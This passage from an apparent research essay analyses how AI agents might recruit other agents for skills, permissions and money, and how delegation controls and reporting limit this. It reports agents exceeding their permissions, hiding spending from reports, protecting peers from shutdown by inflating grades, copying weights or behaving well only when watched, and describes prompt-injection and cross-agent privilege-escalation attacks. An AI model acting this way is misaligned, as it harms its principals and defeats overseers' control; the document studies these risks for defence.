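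Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured what happens when the first condition fails. Their model is close to the formula above, multiplying the success rates on the steps and applying a penalty for each handover, except that an agent's success rate falls as its working text grows. They tested this by having one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, keep a running balance through a long ledger. Working alone, it got 2.7% of steps wrong when it had fewer than 2,000 tokens to read and 71% when it had more than 36,000.

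In the team version, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a short note for the next agent. Anchan and Sen predicted both systems' success rates from the single agent's error rates and a separate test of the notes. A ledger counted as correct if the model got every entry right, apart from percentage fees, and every note carried the balance forward unchanged.

| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Team: predicted | Team: observed |
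|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team beat the single agent at every ledger length, and the predictions were within nine points of the results. The estimated penalty corresponds to a reliability of about 0.96 per handover, although the data are compatible with anything from 0.84 to no loss. Even at 0.96, the 19 handovers in a ledger of 100 transactions would roughly halve the team's chance of success. The team wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, mostly in notes, and about the same number on the longest.

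Every agent in this team ran on the same model, so none had a special skill. The team benefited because each agent started with little to read. A lone agent could get much the same benefit without recruiting another, by periodically writing itself a note and starting afresh. For the same reason, extra copies soon stop being useful. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), adding agents that ran on the same model improved performance at first and then reduced it, most sharply on reasoning tasks, and teams of small models did not benefit.

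### Splitting the task and judging the answer

The gains from combining agents depend on how the task is split, and experts still did this much better than software in one comparison that Anchan and Sen discuss. Jwalapuram and colleagues had models track investors' transactions through long tables of prices. A split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57% to 96.5%, while systems that devised their own teams gained at most 6.6 points. A better split doesn't help an agent that can't do the individual parts. The expert's split raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1% to 22.6%.

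A weak agent can lead stronger ones with some success. In *AOrchestra* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 49% alone and 57% when led by a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When Gemini 3 Flash was also the lead, the score was 80%. The team with the weak lead missed most of this gain and cost about five times as much per task as Gemini alone. With a lead trained for the role, the team scored 68%.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams with strong helpers and a weak lead did better than teams with weak helpers and a strong lead, for models from all three companies tested. This is the more worrying pattern for recruitment, because it means a recruiter can be less capable than the agents it enlists. But strong helpers generally did worse under a weak lead than under one as strong as they were, except with Anthropic's models.

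A recruiter also has to choose the right helper. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes a pilot study in which two models were told to get the best results at the lowest cost and could choose among four helpers. Qwen3-8B sent 73% of its requests to GPT-5, and GPT-5 sent 98% of its requests to itself or its smaller version. Neither seems to have matched helpers to problems very carefully. Always asking the strongest helper is a reasonable strategy for an agent that doesn't pay for help, but it would miss specialists.

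The hardest part of combining agents may be recognising a correct answer. *SciOrch* (Guo, Xue et al., 2026) tested several leading models on difficult science questions that involved reading figures. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 42% correctly. At least one of three models was right on 74% of the questions, and at least one of all the models tested was right on 89%. A system that chose among the models' answers would reach these higher figures only if it always picked a correct answer when there was one.

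Guo and colleagues then trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to divide up such questions, send the pieces to larger, much stronger models and write the final answer. This model resembles the trained splitter that Jones and colleagues had suggested, but it was trained for harmless tasks. It scored 56.7% on a test drawn from two sets of questions, 3.7 points more than the best single model. On the part of the test that came from the original set, however, it scored 49.3%, much closer to the 42% that one model managed than to the 74% that three could have reached between them.

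A recruiter that can check answers can also ask again when one is wrong. Suppose, to use another invented number, that a recruit gets a part right half the time. With three independent attempts, a recruiter that can recognise a correct answer has an 87.5% chance of getting one, compared with 50% for a recruiter that can't. In practice the attempts are rarely independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Asking different models can help, but *Slm-mux* (2025) warns that one confident, mistaken model can outweigh others that are right. Recruitment should therefore help most on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing code.

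A single agent can achieve some of these gains on its own. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), one agent with a library of written skills came close to a team's performance while using far fewer tokens, until the library held too many similar skills for the agent to choose well among them. The baseline for measuring capability gain should therefore also include any such skills the agent has been given and the notes it can write to itself.

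## Gaining access, compute and money through other agents

The history society's agent turned to the archive's agent for a login rather than a skill. Recruiting a skilled agent raises the chance of success, but the right permission can make an impossible task easy, even if the agent that holds it is no more capable than the recruiter.

### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare gave its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging notes, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no authority to write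 to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the notes.

The problem, according to Hardy, is that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the company and some from the user, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have to supply a token for that file, which the user would not have.

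*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent that lacks a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the receiving agent treats the request as legitimate. On platforms that let agents launch sub-agents, an agent might also create one that has the missing permission. People can make such requests too. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), if an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, the agent should apply the employee's permissions, not its own.

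### Why plain language makes it worse

The compiler received the file name as a separate input, but a language model receives its principal's instructions, other agents' messages and document contents as one body of text, and it has to infer which parts to act on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the model's decision is probabilistic and depends on wording, and that the authority behind a request may be spread across people, companies, sub-agents and services.

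Prompt injection takes advantage of this. An injection is direct if the attacker writes to the agent, and indirect if the agent retrieves text the attacker planted. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that an agent hijacked this way can pass a forged claim of authority to more privileged agents, even though its standing instructions haven't changed.

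*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with a search agent and an agent that controls a smart lock. The researchers gave the search agent malicious instructions, and its messages led the lock agent to use privileges that the search agent lacked. An honest search agent could cause the same attack if it retrieved planted text. The lock agent had no reliable way to tell either request from a legitimate one.

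### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run support desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can call on one another. In late 2025 AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, showed how a user with very few permissions could exploit this.

Three default settings let the agents find each other: the available language models supported discovery, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable. When an agent couldn't complete a request, a component called the Orchestrator searched the team for one that could. AppOmni says that most users, and even administrators, don't realise this component exists.

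Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, set up two standard ServiceNow agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, while the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket as that user containing an indirect prompt injection. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it followed the planted instructions and enlisted the second agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into one the user could read. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

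The categorising agent had the same permissions as the agent it recruited, but it lacked a tool for changing records. Unless someone configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the interaction, in this case the administrator. The person who wrote the ticket had few permissions. A check on whether the administrator could read and edit these tickets would therefore have approved every step.

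ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended the agents to behave this way, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni recommends that a person approve each use of tools that change records or send email, and that administrators keep the setting that overrides these approvals turned off. It also advises dividing agents into small teams by task, so that a hijacked agent can reach fewer others, and monitoring whether agents stray from their original task. AppOmni sells a product that does this monitoring, but customers can make the other changes in ServiceNow's own settings.

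### Coding agents that change each other's settings

One agent can also take control of another without sending it a request. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in September 2025 in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Programmers often use two coding agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, on the same project. In Rehberger's attack, a prompt injection hijacks one agent and makes it edit the other's settings. When the programmer next uses the second agent, it loads the altered settings and runs the attacker's code. The second agent could then edit the first agent's settings, giving the first more freedom too.

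The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that well-designed agents could no longer change their own settings, but that when several ran on one machine, one agent could change another's settings. Rehberger reported his demonstration to Microsoft, which didn't consider it severe enough to need an immediate fix. He recommends preventing agents from accessing each other's settings and requiring the user's approval before an agent writes to sensitive files.

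### The path and the motive

A human attacker starts the ServiceNow and Rehberger attacks, but a misaligned agent could use the same methods. It wouldn't need anyone to plant a ticket, because it could ask another agent for help or edit the settings file itself if its tools allowed. But these cases provide no evidence about how often an agent would do so on its own.

Kanchi (2026) studied a related behaviour with no attacker giving instructions in *Permitted but Unauthorized*. Two agents running on the same model each prepared a software release on shared machines. Each agent had permission to cancel or restart either release, but its written assignment covered only its own. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether the software listed an action against the other agent's release as an option, and whether it stated what that action would achieve.

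With all three present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other release in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. None of these models interfered when the action was unlisted, although they still had the tool to do it. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs. This was sabotage rather than recruitment, since the other agent did no work for the one that interfered. But it shows that some models will use access beyond their assignment for ordinary competitive reasons, and that their behavior depends heavily on how software presents the option.

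### Borrowed compute and money

A recruited agent can supply processing time, paid subscriptions, accounts with other services and sometimes a way to spend money, all at its own principal's expense. A spending limit on the recruiting agent therefore doesn't limit the total resources that go into the recruiting agent's task.

The best evidence of this outside a laboratory is a case from 4 May 2026, when a user of X got two AI systems to transfer cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* reports that the user sent the wallet a membership token for Bankr, whose trading agent, Bankrbot, could make transfers, and then asked Grok to translate a message written in Morse code. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok's public reply contained the decoded instruction and Bankrbot's tag, and Bankrbot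 carried out the instruction. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. The recipient reportedly sold the transferred tokens soon afterwards, and linked funds were later returned or converted.

Grok translated a message, and Bankrbot treated the translation as an order. The attacker's prompt is no longer online, so some details are uncertain, but the case shows that one AI system's output can cause another to spend real money without anyone stealing the wallet's key. Nothing suggests that Grok was trying to obtain the money.

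*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed. On 26 June 2026, an internal model needed tokens to run an app on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, but its prompt gave it no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free tokens, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases were public, and it found one with enough to cover the fees. It considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out only in an audit three months later.

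This is better evidence of propensity than the Grok case, though the stakes were tiny and the model did not involve another agent. Neither case shows an agent seeking out another agent to get its money.

The evidence on gaining compute through other agents is weaker. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. The agents sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some used resources uncontrollably. This suggests that a misaligned AI might get an agent to use compute at its owner's expense just by asking, but the requests in the study came from researchers looking for failures.

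### Passing on less authority at each step

The main remedy is to narrow authority with each delegation, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend. Security engineers call this attenuation. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly illustrates delegation with a payer, a bookkeeping agent and a banking agent. In a similar chain with invented numbers, the history society's treasurer wants to pay a $115 invoice from the leaflet's printer.

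| Agent | May read | May pay | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's agent | All invoices | Any approved supplier | $200 |
| Bookkeeping agent | The printer's invoice | The printer | $120 |
| Banking agent | Nothing | The printer, once | $115 |

Let *G*₁, *G*₂ and *G*₃ be the sets of actions that the three agents may take. Each set contains the next:

*G*₃ ⊆ *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁.

The banking agent therefore can't do anything that the treasurer didn't authorise the society's agent to do. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this for delegation chains of any length. If no delegation adds permissions or removes conditions, and each one passes a check before anyone acts on it, the last agent can't have more authority than the original grant gave.

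Now suppose the invoice contains a prompt injection telling the bookkeeping agent to send $900 to a stranger. Even if the agent obeys and nobody detects the injection, it can't create a valid authorisation for that payment, because it is authorised to pay only the printer. The worst payment it can order is $120 to the printer, which is $5 too much.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes one way to enforce the rule. Each agent that delegates signs a token containing part of its own authority. Before allowing an action, the software checks every signature from the last token to the first. It also confirms that no step widened the authority and that nobody has revoked any part of the chain. Like Hardy's token for a file, each token carries the permission along with the request.

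These checks can be fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a system, cA2A, that tested them on 5,400 generated chains over A2A and took about 0.22 milliseconds per step. Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, notes that some token formats let the holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting its issuer. However, no major identity provider natively supported the two best-known formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, according to Kolhe, who works for Okta, an identity software company.

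Spending limits also need a running total across agents. If the society's agent gives two bookkeeping agents $120 each, neither amount exceeds the $200 limit, but together they could spend $240. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore uses software outside the agents to track a shared budget and update it before each action.

### Shared credentials

The chain in the table works only if each agent has its own credentials. If all three use the society's bank login, the bookkeeping agent can skip the banking agent and pay the stranger directly. The bank would see a valid login, and its records might not show which agent used it.

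Kanchi describes an incident involving Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. An agent that sorted bug reports shared credentials with the system that published new versions. A prompt injection compromised the agent and led to an unauthorised release. Leftover credentials can cause similar problems. In July 2026, an OpenAI model used signing-key material from earlier agents to make an administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

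Giving every agent only the permissions it needs for its current task would help. But Kanchi argues that organisations can't do this at scale, because they set permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments may change every hour. Systems like Muruaga's are meant to solve this by calculating the narrower permissions automatically, though someone still has to specify what each task requires.

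### Recruits that use their own authority

Attenuation limits the authority the recruiter passes on, but a recruit may already have its own, as the archive's agent did. The banking agent could exceed the limits in the table if it had standing access to the society's account and accepted any plausible request.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how this can happen inside one organisation. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own authority was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the instruction. The service can verify who is calling but can't detect that an earlier agent dropped a restriction.

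Muruaga's answer is to limit each agent to the overlap between the authority it receives and the authority its own role allows. If *S*ᵢ is the authority of agent *i* in the chain and *R*ᵢ is what its role permits, then

*S*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *R*ᵢ.

Restrictions, by contrast, accumulate, so an agent inherits every prohibition that applied earlier in the chain. Under this rule, the archive's agent couldn't fetch the scan for the society's agent, because the society's agent had no right to it.

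The rule is harder to apply between organisations. Both would need compatible software, and an A2A request doesn't by itself show what the caller's principal allowed. The rule could also block useful services. For example, a library's agent may exist to look things up in databases that the public can't search directly. Its operator would have to decide which permissions the agent may use for strangers, and for what purposes.

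The ServiceNow case shows that limiting agents to the authority of the person who started the task isn't enough, because the administrator who started it had permission to do everything the agents did. Allowing the agents only to categorise that ticket would have stopped the copying.

Authority checks also can't catch every false statement. In another of Kanchi's tests, agents handling security incidents competed for a shared slot that went to the most severe incident. Each agent's assignment allowed it to edit its own incident, so it could take the slot from the other by exaggerating the severity. Kanchi tested two defences that stopped agents from acting on each other's incidents, but neither detected the exaggeration.

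### Small permissions that add up

An agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Recruitment can let two agents do the same, with one reading the files and the other sending the email.

Muruaga's system keeps a record of earlier actions and blocks prohibited combinations. Muruaga tested it by inserting an attacker's action into each run after the first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. In AgentDojo, a standard set of security tests for agents, the system cut the success rate of data-theft attacks from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of work, to zero. It also blocked some legitimate work, reducing the share of tasks agents completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 points in another.

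Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, found a similar problem without any attack. They gave an agent running on Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which it could share individual pieces of information but had to keep the total below a limit. It exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made little difference, leaving 20 violations in 60 runs. There were no violations with a guard that tracked everything the agent had disclosed. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

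Even a monitor that remembers a whole run can miss some leaks. Suppose a scheduling agent may reveal when its principal is free but not why the principal is busy. It offers a meeting at 10 o'clock if the principal's other appointment is routine and at 11 o'clock if it is a confidential interview, although the same times are free in both cases. Either offer is acceptable alone, but together they show that the secret affected the agent's choice. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines runs separately and never raises a false alarm can't detect any such leak. To do so, it would have to compare runs or accept some false alarms.

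Even the simpler combinations are harder to catch when an agent recruits another organisation's agent. Muruaga's guarantees assume that a common system records every action and that the attacker can't work across separate sessions. If one company's agent reads a file and another company's agent sends the email, each company may have a complete record of its own agent's permitted actions but no record of the combination.

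## Why another agent would agree, refuse or report

When one company's agent asks another company's agent to read a file or send an email, the second agent can agree, refuse, or report the request to its principal. A misaligned AI recruiting other agents may need only one or two to agree, but a single report can expose it.

### Requests that look like ordinary work

Agents spend most of their time doing what messages ask, so they may agree to a recruiter's request because nothing about it stands out. *Agents of Chaos* describes some of the most detailed examples, using agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. One researcher asked two agents that belonged to somebody else to run commands, transfer files and disclose emails that might be private. They did most of what the researcher asked, even when a request had no clear purpose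 and did nothing for their owner. They refused a more suspicious-looking request to transfer their configuration files.

Another researcher complained to an agent called Ash about lost emails, said time was running out, and asked for a table of all recent messages. Ash sent 124 records, mostly of other people's correspondence, and then the full text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. An agent called Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

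The researchers were looking for failures rather than measuring how often they happen, so these cases show only that such requests can work. The requests also came from people, and an agent might respond differently to another agent.

AI agents may be more compliant than people in the same position. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI agents were more likely than human agents to comply with requests for profitable misconduct. But those requests came from the agents' own principals, and agents should be less likely to comply with a stranger's request.

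### Payment and favours

An agent whose operator rents it out will accept paid work because that is its job. The agent doesn't have to value the money, which goes to the operator through a system such as x402. In this case, payment mostly makes a recruiter's request look like normal business.

An agent with long-term goals of its own would have a stronger reason to trade. Arbel and colleagues argue that money, energy and especially compute are essential to an AI whatever its goals. Current agents show little sign of accumulating resources for later use. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could schedule their own work but very rarely did, and they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this.

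There is some evidence of agents exchanging favours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, describes a few trades. In one, two agents each wanted to keep an altered program in a shared store. One offered to watch over the other's copy if the other did the same, so that the arrangement would survive if either crashed. The other agent then set up the checks.

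An agent may also agree because it would lose little by helping. METR found that some OpenAI agents acted as "recruiters". They looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. One recruiter argued that its target had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others.

### Deceived recruits

A recruiter can also lie about who it is or what it wants. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers gave an agent called Jarvis a mailbox containing its fictional owner's Social Security number and bank details. A researcher who wasn't the owner wrote to Jarvis about an invented project, named the owner and claimed to have a deadline. Jarvis listed the recent emails and then supplied their contents, including the Social Security number and bank details. It had refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but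 left it in when asked for the whole email.

Jarvis seems to have judged the request by its wording rather than by what it would reveal. Brown and colleagues' results with GPT-5 suggest that a recruiter may not have to lie if it can divide a job into harmless-looking pieces. Training an agent to refuse harmful requests helps only if the agent can recognize them.

### Trust in fellow agents

A model might obey another agent when it would refuse a person. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get each of 18 models available in July 2025 to install harmful software on the computer it was using. The instruction came from a user, from a document that the model retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. Seventeen models obeyed the user at least once, 15 obeyed the document and all 18 obeyed the other agent.

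The result is weaker evidence of special trust in other agents than it seems. Only one model, a version of Llama 4, refused the user and obeyed the other agent. Two more, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, resisted the document but had already obeyed the user. Each model faced up to 18 attempts per route, and one success was enough to count it as vulnerable. The 100% figure therefore means that every model gave in at least once, but doesn't show how often.

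Unlike the other agents, the recruits also had the sole job of carrying out instructions from the agent that called them, so they may have complied because of that role and not because the caller was an AI. A cleaner test would change only the sender and keep the role and message the same. However, the calling agent passed on the command without the persuasive text in the user's version, and the recruits still ran it.

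Lupinacci and colleagues also suggest that models comply because they treat having a tool as permission to use it. Five models carried out the user's instruction after recognising it as malicious. If models do treat tools this way, any agent with useful tools would be easier to recruit, whoever was asking.

More recent results are mixed. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, working under a lead agent made GPT-5.4 refuse more or fewer harmful browser tasks, depending on how the lead sent its instructions. An agent's decision to refuse may therefore depend as much on how a request is sent as on who sends it.

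### Helping other AIs

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) supports the idea that AIs might side with one another. The study gave eight models tasks in which following instructions would lead to another agent's shutdown. In one task, the model graded the other agent's financial results, and an honest grade would be low enough to trigger the shutdown. In another, the model was told to move only recent files off a server that was about to close, which meant leaving behind an older file containing the other agent's weights.

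Nobody told the models to protect the other agent. They saw only a record of their previous work with it, which rated trust at 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All eight models sometimes protected it by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown setting, copying its weights elsewhere, or grading honestly only when they believed someone was watching. The highest rate was 99%. Models protected cooperative agents more often, but they also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative.

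*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of these models, mostly confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and also got different results from its first run, perhaps because Google had updated the model.

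The replication also produced the main objection to reading this as loyalty among AIs. The researchers replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and kept everything else the same. The four models they tested protected the person about as often as the AI. Either reluctance to harm a colleague or a habit of generous grading would explain both results. The researchers did not investigate the cause.

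Confusion about instructions doesn't fully explain the models' misbehaviour. In 99% of the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification. More reasoning increased the misbehaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

A further problem with applying these tests to recruitment is that the other agent never asked for anything. A model that won't help to shut down another agent might still refuse to give it a password. But the effect of past cooperation is relevant, because a recruiter could do a few honest favours before making an improper request. It could also edit the record of past cooperation if it had access. There is some sign of a wider tendency to help outside these tests. METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly out of a general inclination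 to help their "peers".

### The chance that nobody reports

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* tested agents in staged cases of misconduct and found that some reported it to outsiders, such as regulators, without being asked and without the user's knowledge. The reporting rate varied widely across model families. Reporting a recruiter should be easier, because the agent would only have to tell its own principal about a stranger's request.

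Even a low rate of reporting can make large-scale recruitment risky. If each agent approached reports with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* approaches all go unreported is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

At *r* = 1%, this is about 37% for 100 approaches and 0.09% for 700.

The calculation is less reassuring when the recruiter needs little help, because it can stop asking once it has enough. Suppose each agent accepts with probability *a*, reports with probability *r*, and otherwise declines and says nothing. If agents that accept never report later, the chance of getting *m* recruits before the first report is

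(*a* / (*a* + *r*))ᵐ.

Suppose each agent approached independently has a 50% chance of agreeing (*a*) and a 1% chance of reporting the approach (*r*). The chance of gaining one recruit before anyone reports is then 98%, falling to 82% for ten recruits and 14% for a hundred. Occasional reporting would therefore be much more likely to stop an agent building a swarm than one that wants a single password.

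The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, is a rough check on the assumption that agents decide independently whether to report. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. If each agent had independently had a 0.43% chance of reporting, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one report. The lack of any known report suggests that either the rate was lower or the agents' decisions were not independent.

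The foundation suggests that one way independence could have failed is through how agents found the message board. An agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that did were probably less inclined to object than a random sample. A recruiter that advertises where only rule-breakers will look would probably also reach agents that are less inclined to object.

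### Recruits that are copies of one model

Recruits that run on the same model don't decide independently, because they have had the same training. A message that persuades one is likely to persuade the others. They can still reach different decisions because of what each has read and done so far, but a flaw in the model's judgement affects all of them.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) shows this kind of herding in the minority game, where players choose between two options and those on the less popular side win. The experiment had 11 agents, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small advantage, which disappeared when there were two or three. Six Pro agents lost to the five weaker ones, because agents that choose alike tend to end up in the majority. Adding private randomness to their choices didn't restore the advantage.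 This was a pilot with one pair of models and at most three runs per condition, and it didn't involve reporting.

In the extreme case, all copies make the same decision. If there is a 1% chance that they report the recruiter, there is a 99% chance that none of them does, however many the recruiter approaches.

A less extreme example, again with invented numbers, shows what variety could add. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being a type that reports one approach in ten and a 90% chance of being a type that never reports, so the average reporting rate is still 1%. A recruiter approaches 700 agents, divided equally among some number of models whose types are independent.

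| Number of different models | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 700 | 0.09% |

The last row matches the original formula, because with 700 models each agent runs on a model of its own, so whether one reports is independent of whether the others do. In general, if *R* is a reporting rate that all the copies share but nobody knows in advance, then

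*E*[(1 − *R*)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − *E*[*R*])ⁿ,

where *E* is an average over the possible rates. Uncertainty about a shared rate can therefore only raise the chance of silence above what the average rate suggests.

This is an argument for running different models in a large population of agents, but variety also makes it more likely that at least one model will agree to a bad request. A recruiter that needs only one helper could benefit, especially if it can work out which agents run on the most compliant model. A2A makes this harder by hiding which model each agent uses, although an agent's replies may reveal it. Different companies' models may also share blind spots if the companies train them in similar ways, so 20 models could provide less protection than the table indicates.

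More reporting also means more false reports. *Agents of Chaos* describes how a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email about a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its email account, and did so after the researcher approved twice. It later described the episode on Moltbook, and an unrelated agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The accusation was wrong, because the password's owner had asked for the deletion. If agents wrongly reported 1% of a million legitimate requests, somebody would have to sort through 10,000 false alarms to find the real recruiters.

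### The recruiter's own problem

Ash also told the researcher that the secret was gone. But the reset had affected only its local email software, and its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. A recruiter relying on an agent like Ash would have wrongly believed that the evidence was destroyed. The recruiter would also have drawn attention to itself, because the reset cut off Ash's access to email and Ash's owner had to set it up again.

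Helpers can also keep working from a mistake after they have the information to correct it. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an experiment in which five agents with different roles in a company shared a mistaken belief. All five received decisive evidence against it in the fifth round, but none changed the company's records, and they wrote five more reports based on that belief.

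Checking recruits' work takes time and money. When Anthropic had teams of agents look for software vulnerabilities, it asked them to review one another's findings and used a separate agent to decide which were new and valid. A recruiter could do the same, but each added reviewer might report it.

A recruit may also have goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues consider an AI that manages a company's assets and delegates work to other AIs. If it gives broad authority to an AI that doesn't share its goals, that AI could take the assets, spend them on its own projects, or break the law in the company's name. They expect a sensible manager to reserve high-level permissions for AIs it is sure share its goals, and to keep auditing and testing them. Like AI developers, a misaligned recruiter has to trust systems whose goals it can't directly inspect.

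Recruiting copies of itself would reduce this risk but not remove it, because copies can have different tasks. METR describes an OpenAI agent that proposed setting traps to learn how an automated scorer worked. Several other agents tried the idea, at some risk to their own tasks. Just before submitting its own work, the agent that had proposed the idea calculated that its trap could endanger its score, so it deleted the trap.

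The OpenAI agents also had trouble directing one another. METR found that they coordinated with messages such as "HOLD" and "VETO", which some agents ignored. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a different agent and triggered an action that nobody wanted. In response, some agents started signing their messages cryptographically, although at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. These problems made the group less efficient but didn't prevent the attack.

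### Training and instructions

*How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that adding ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a model receives before any request. This is the largest reported effect of instructions, but the comparison changed the prompt and the software together, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. It also measured break-ins, and an agent that stops breaking into systems could still agree to run an errand for another agent.

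The peer-trust experiment provides little evidence about what better instructions could do. Lupinacci and colleagues used minimal prompts, such as a request to complete tasks "efficiently and securely", to test the models' built-in caution. A prompt telling agents to treat messages from other agents as requests from strangers might have produced quite different results.

There is some evidence that newer models behave better. In Kanchi's experiment, the two newer Claude models never interfered with the other agent's work. But the experiment didn't test whether agents would refuse a rival's request, and it doesn't show which part of the newer models' training caused the difference.

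Training can also change the form of a problem without reducing it much. The replication of the peer-preservation study tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of training. The rates of its four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3 percentage points after the first stage, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 after the third. Between the first and third stages, copying another agent's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer that tested only for copied weights would have concluded that training had mostly solved the problem. Larger models may respond differently.

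There is even less evidence on reporting. Purcell and colleagues had 600 people instruct a human or AI agent that reported die rolls, where a false report could earn more money at a charity's expense. They then tested the effect of third-party observers and concluded that whistleblowers can contain the damage. But a third-party observer has no part in the arrangement, whereas a recruiter can offer a recruit something in return for its silence.

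In the peer-preservation tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly refused to take part in a shutdown they considered unethical. Open refusal is easier for a principal to deal with than secret sabotage, but these cases also show that a greater willingness to refuse can interfere with legitimate instructions.

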